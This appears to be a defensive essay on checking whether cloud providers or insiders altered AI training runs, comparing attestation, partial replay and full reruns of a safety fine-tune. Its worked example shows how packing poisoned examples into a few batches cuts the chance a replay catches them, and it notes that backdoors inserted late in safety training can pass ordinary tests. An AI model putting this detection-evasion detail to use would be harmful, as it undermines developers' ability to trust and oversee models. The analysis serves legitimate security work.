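The case against simply trusting a rented machine has four premises:

1. Conclusions about a model's safety depend on the training run being the one the developer specified.
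2. Someone at the provider could change the run.
3. Ordinary tests of the finished model would miss the change.
4. The expected harm is greater than the cost of checking.

If all four premises are true, the developer should either check the run or do it somewhere else. Each premise is open to dispute, and the argument is stronger for some kinds of training than for others.

### Research findings and deployed models

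Safety research rarely depends on a single run. Suppose a laboratory tests a method for training a model to refuse harmful requests. Before training, the model complies with 20% of them. Five training runs with different random seeds reduce this to 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 15%. The 15% result might come from tampering, a faulty chip or chance, but the method still appears to work. If another laboratory gets similar results on its own machines, tampering is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

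This is a good reason not to worry much about a single altered run in a published experiment. It is less reassuring if all five runs used the same provider, because one altered library or driver could shift every result in the same direction. In that case, repeating the experiment with another provider is more informative than running five more seeds.

Replication also does little to protect a model that people will use. The developer deploys one set of weights, and a backdoor in those weights would do harm even if other runs were clean. The same is true of a model trained to monitor other AI systems. A faithful training run therefore matters most for deployed models and least for findings that several groups have reproduced.

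### Who at the provider could change a run

A large cloud provider would lose a great deal if customers caught it altering their models. Amazon would also damage its own investments if it sabotaged Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to come, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon.

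Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers are also competitors, which might put their own need for chips first or learn about Anthropic's business from its use of their machines. A provider could do either without interfering with the training.

Defenders of the cloud also argue that many employees would notice an attack, but this depends on how many people the attack needs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly argue that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Skipping much of a large run would probably involve a team, but changing a few steps on an ordinary virtual machine might take only one administrator. Confidential computing makes such changes harder, although the physical attacks on memory show that it doesn't stop a provider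 determined to cheat.

The argument about reputation is less clear for the newer cloud companies. A small provider with one enormous customer has even more to lose from a scandal than Amazon, but it may also have fewer people watching its administrators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reports a six-year deal to rent capacity in West Virginia, and Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports one for 457 megawatts of AMD hardware. These machines may run finished models rather than train new ones.

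A customer can therefore reasonably trust a large provider's management not to alter a run. But the customer also has to consider individual employees, and intruders who have taken over employees' accounts, because neither group has to weigh the company's future revenue.

### Careless changes and careful ones

Ordinary tests catch many large, careless changes. A saboteur's backdoor may also fail if the saboteur misjudges the format of the training data, and later training could weaken it.

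But the attackers who get past testing are the careful ones. A safety team that tested the fine-tuned models of Souly and colleagues without knowing the trigger would have concluded that its training had worked. So the objection is right about negligence and crude fraud, but it gives little reassurance about a deliberate backdoor.

Safety training is also a convenient target because it is usually short and often comes near the end of development, when there is less training left that could undo an attacker's changes.

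### What a check has to be worth

Let p be the probability that someone alters the run in a way that ordinary tests miss, q the chance that an extra check catches it, H the harm it would otherwise do and C the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

p · q · H > C, or p > C / (q · H)

Suppose a check costs $10,000, mostly in staff time, and an undetected backdoor would do $10 million of damage. If the check has an 87% chance of catching the backdoor, it pays for itself when the probability of tampering is above about 1 in 870. If that chance is only 2%, the probability has to be above 1 in 20, so a cheap check that rarely works can be worse value than an expensive one that usually does.

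Nobody has a good estimate of p for a large cloud provider, because the evidence of cheating involves resellers of finished models. The probability of faulty chips is much better known and much higher, and Google's experience with Gemini suggests that a long run on a large cluster will probably contain some silent errors. Most of these errors do little harm, but catching the rest may make replay worth paying for even if the developer trusts everyone at the provider.

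A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the money would be better spent on other defences. Stealing an engineer's password is easier than recruiting a technician inside a data centre, and publishing poisoned web pages for a developer to collect is easier still. An attacker would normally choose one of these easier routes, so a developer with weak passwords should not spend the first $10,000 of its security budget on replaying training steps.

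Replay helps against some of the easier attacks. If an intruder uses stolen credentials to alter a job while it is running, the result will not match a replay from the customer's own copy of the code and data. But if the intruder edits that copy first, the replay will repeat those edits, along with any poisoned data that was in the dataset when the customer hashed it. Customers should therefore secure their accounts, code and data before they start checking the provider, because every check uses those as its reference.

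### What changes when a developer owns the hardware

A developer that owns and operates its machines no longer has to trust a cloud provider's administrators or technicians, but it still buys the chips, firmware and much of the software from others.

A company's "own data centre" may still be managed by another firm. Forlini describes Anthropic Direct, a programme intended to reduce the company's dependence on its competitors. Outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic (2025) had earlier announced a $50 billion investment in data centres that Fluidstack would build to suit Anthropic's work. A building designed for one customer is easier to inspect and separates that customer from others, but if a partner manages it, the partner's staff can still reach the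 machines.

| Who or what could alter the run | Rented cloud machines | Leased centre that a partner manages | Developer's own machines and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's staff | Yes | No | No |
| Partner's staff | No | Yes | No |
| Developer's own staff, or someone using their accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes, with physical access as well |
| Chip designer, through firmware or a compiler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
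| Anyone who handles a server before delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty chip | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last four rows show why ownership isn't a substitute for checking. A compiler bug would affect an owned TPU the same way as a rented one. Owning the building even adds a risk, because the developer's own insiders can now open the servers.

Small organisations may also be worse at security than the companies they rent from. A university group that runs its own few GPU servers doesn't have to trust Amazon's employees, but it also goes without Amazon's guards, security team and replacement parts. Such a group would often do better to rent machines for training and own one server for checking the results.

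### RAND's levels, OpenAI's proposal and Baker's six layers

RAND, an American research institute, offers a way to decide how strong an attacker to plan for. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
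| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

A dishonest cloud technician would belong at level 3, and a government that secretly installed devices in servers would belong at level 4 or 5. The report recommends confidential computing, strict limits on who can access the weights, and, for the highest level, training on completely isolated networks.

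These levels are about theft, so a developer can't assume that a high level guarantees a faithful run. Preventing theft can even conflict with verifying the run, because Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, while replaying steps at a second provider means sending checkpoints to another company. A developer equally worried about theft and tampering would do better to replay steps on its own machine.

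OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, also from 2024, called for trusted computing on the accelerators. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity and prove that it was genuine. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and only an authorised party's GPUs could decrypt them. OpenAI reasoned that developers have to keep weights on connected machines to use them, so they need a defence that still works after an attacker has taken over the host or the storage.

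NVIDIA's confidential GPUs now provide a good part of this. OpenAI has since added other defences, and in the GPT-6 Astra system card it lists stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything the models do. Encrypting checkpoints mainly protects against theft. It also protects against alteration if the encryption is authenticated, meaning decryption fails when someone has changed the file. Even then, it can't show that the training step that produced the file was correct.

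Baker and colleagues consider a different suspect. They ask how countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, for example a rule that developers must test powerful models before releasing them widely. The suspect is the developer, perhaps with a government's help, and the checker may not be allowed to see the code, data or weights. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews:

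- security features inside the AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with repeating some of the work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a failure in one would not defeat the whole system. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined violators could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as how to check that a manufactured chip matches its design.

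A cloud customer has an easier task in some ways, because it already has the code and data and doesn't have to search the world for secret data centres. But it can't send inspectors or intelligence officers into a provider such as Amazon. The idea that transfers best is probably the small trusted cluster, which Baker and colleagues want both sides to be able to secure physically. For a customer, this could be a single server in a locked room.

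### Checking a 5,000-step safety fine-tune

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights to refuse dangerous requests. The job has 5,000 steps, each on 64 examples of 2,000 tokens, and runs on eight rented GPUs. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, one step takes about two seconds, and the whole job takes 2.7 hours, or 21 GPU-hours. The developer is choosing between attestation, replaying 2% of the steps at a second provider, and repeating the whole run there.

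With **attestation alone**, the job might take about 13% longer on eight Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, or some 20 extra minutes. An administrator outside the virtual machine can't alter even one step if the protection holds, but a provider that can forge a report can alter all 5,000. The chance of catching bad steps therefore depends on who the attacker is, not on how many steps are bad.

Attestation from a virtual security chip alone would be a weaker choice than a confidential virtual machine, because it doesn't protect the training program's memory from the host. The prototype that Aguirre and Millet describe ran on rented Azure GPUs and relied on such a chip. They note that no third party had audited the prototype and that its robustness was untested.

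By the sampling formula, replaying 100 of the 5,000 steps, or 2%, gives an 87% chance of catching at least one bad step if there are 100, an 18% chance if there are ten and a 2% chance if there is only one. The replay itself takes only about 26 minutes on one GPU. If an attacker scattered 250 bad examples through the data at random, they would land in about 244 different steps, and the chance of catching at least one of those steps would be 99%. If the attacker packed the examples into four batches, the chance would fall to 8%, although a backdoor may need more examples when they are concentrated like this.

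Storage is a bigger problem than computation. A full checkpoint is 96 gigabytes, so saving one after every step would mean writing that much every two seconds and keeping 480 terabytes in all. Saving one every 50 steps reduces the total to just under 10 terabytes. The developer can then replay two whole intervals, which is still 100 steps. If 100 bad steps are scattered at random, the chance of catching at least one is still 87%. But an attacker who puts all 100 into two intervals has only a 4% chance of being caught.

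Repeating the full run with another provider takes another 21 GPU-hours. If both providers use the same type and arrangement of GPU, with deterministic software, the developer only has to compare two hashes of the final weights. Any difference reveals a problem, even if only one step was wrong. The developer doesn't need to save all the checkpoints unless the hashes differ and it wants to find where the runs diverged.

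Comparing two training runs works only if the runs repeat exactly. Otherwise the developer has to replay every interval from a saved checkpoint and accept small differences between the results. Collusion or a shared faulty driver could also make both runs wrong in the same way.

| | Attestation alone | Replay of 2% | Full second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | About 13% | 2%, plus up to about 8% for exact repetition | 100%, plus up to about 8% on each run |
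| Chance of catching one bad step | High against an administrator, low against a provider that can forge reports | 2% | Near 100% |
| Chance of catching 100 bad steps | The same | 87% if scattered | Near 100% |
| Random chip fault | Missed | Caught if it affects a replayed step | Caught if it changes the weights |
| Checkpoints to keep | None for the check | 10 to 480 terabytes | None, unless the hashes differ |
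| Who else sees the data and weights | Nobody, if the protection holds | The second provider | The second provider |

For a job this small, the full second run is the best choice. It doubles the computation, but 21 GPU-hours cost little compared with the staff time needed to set up any of these checks. A developer that wants to keep the data and weights away from a second provider can repeat the job in an afternoon on its own eight-GPU server, if the GPUs are the same type. Attestation is also worth adding if the training data is sensitive, because neither kind of replay prevents the first provider from copying it.

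Pretraining is too large to replay in full. A second run of GPT-6 Astra would need another 100,000 GPUs for as long as the first, and replaying even 1% of the steps would take as much computation as 1,000 of those GPUs running throughout. The only realistic option is to replay a small sample of steps, which would probably miss a single bad one. This also limits what replay can show about the safety fine-tune, which starts from a pretrained checkpoint. If that checkpoint contained a backdoor, two matching fine-tuning runs would both inherit it.
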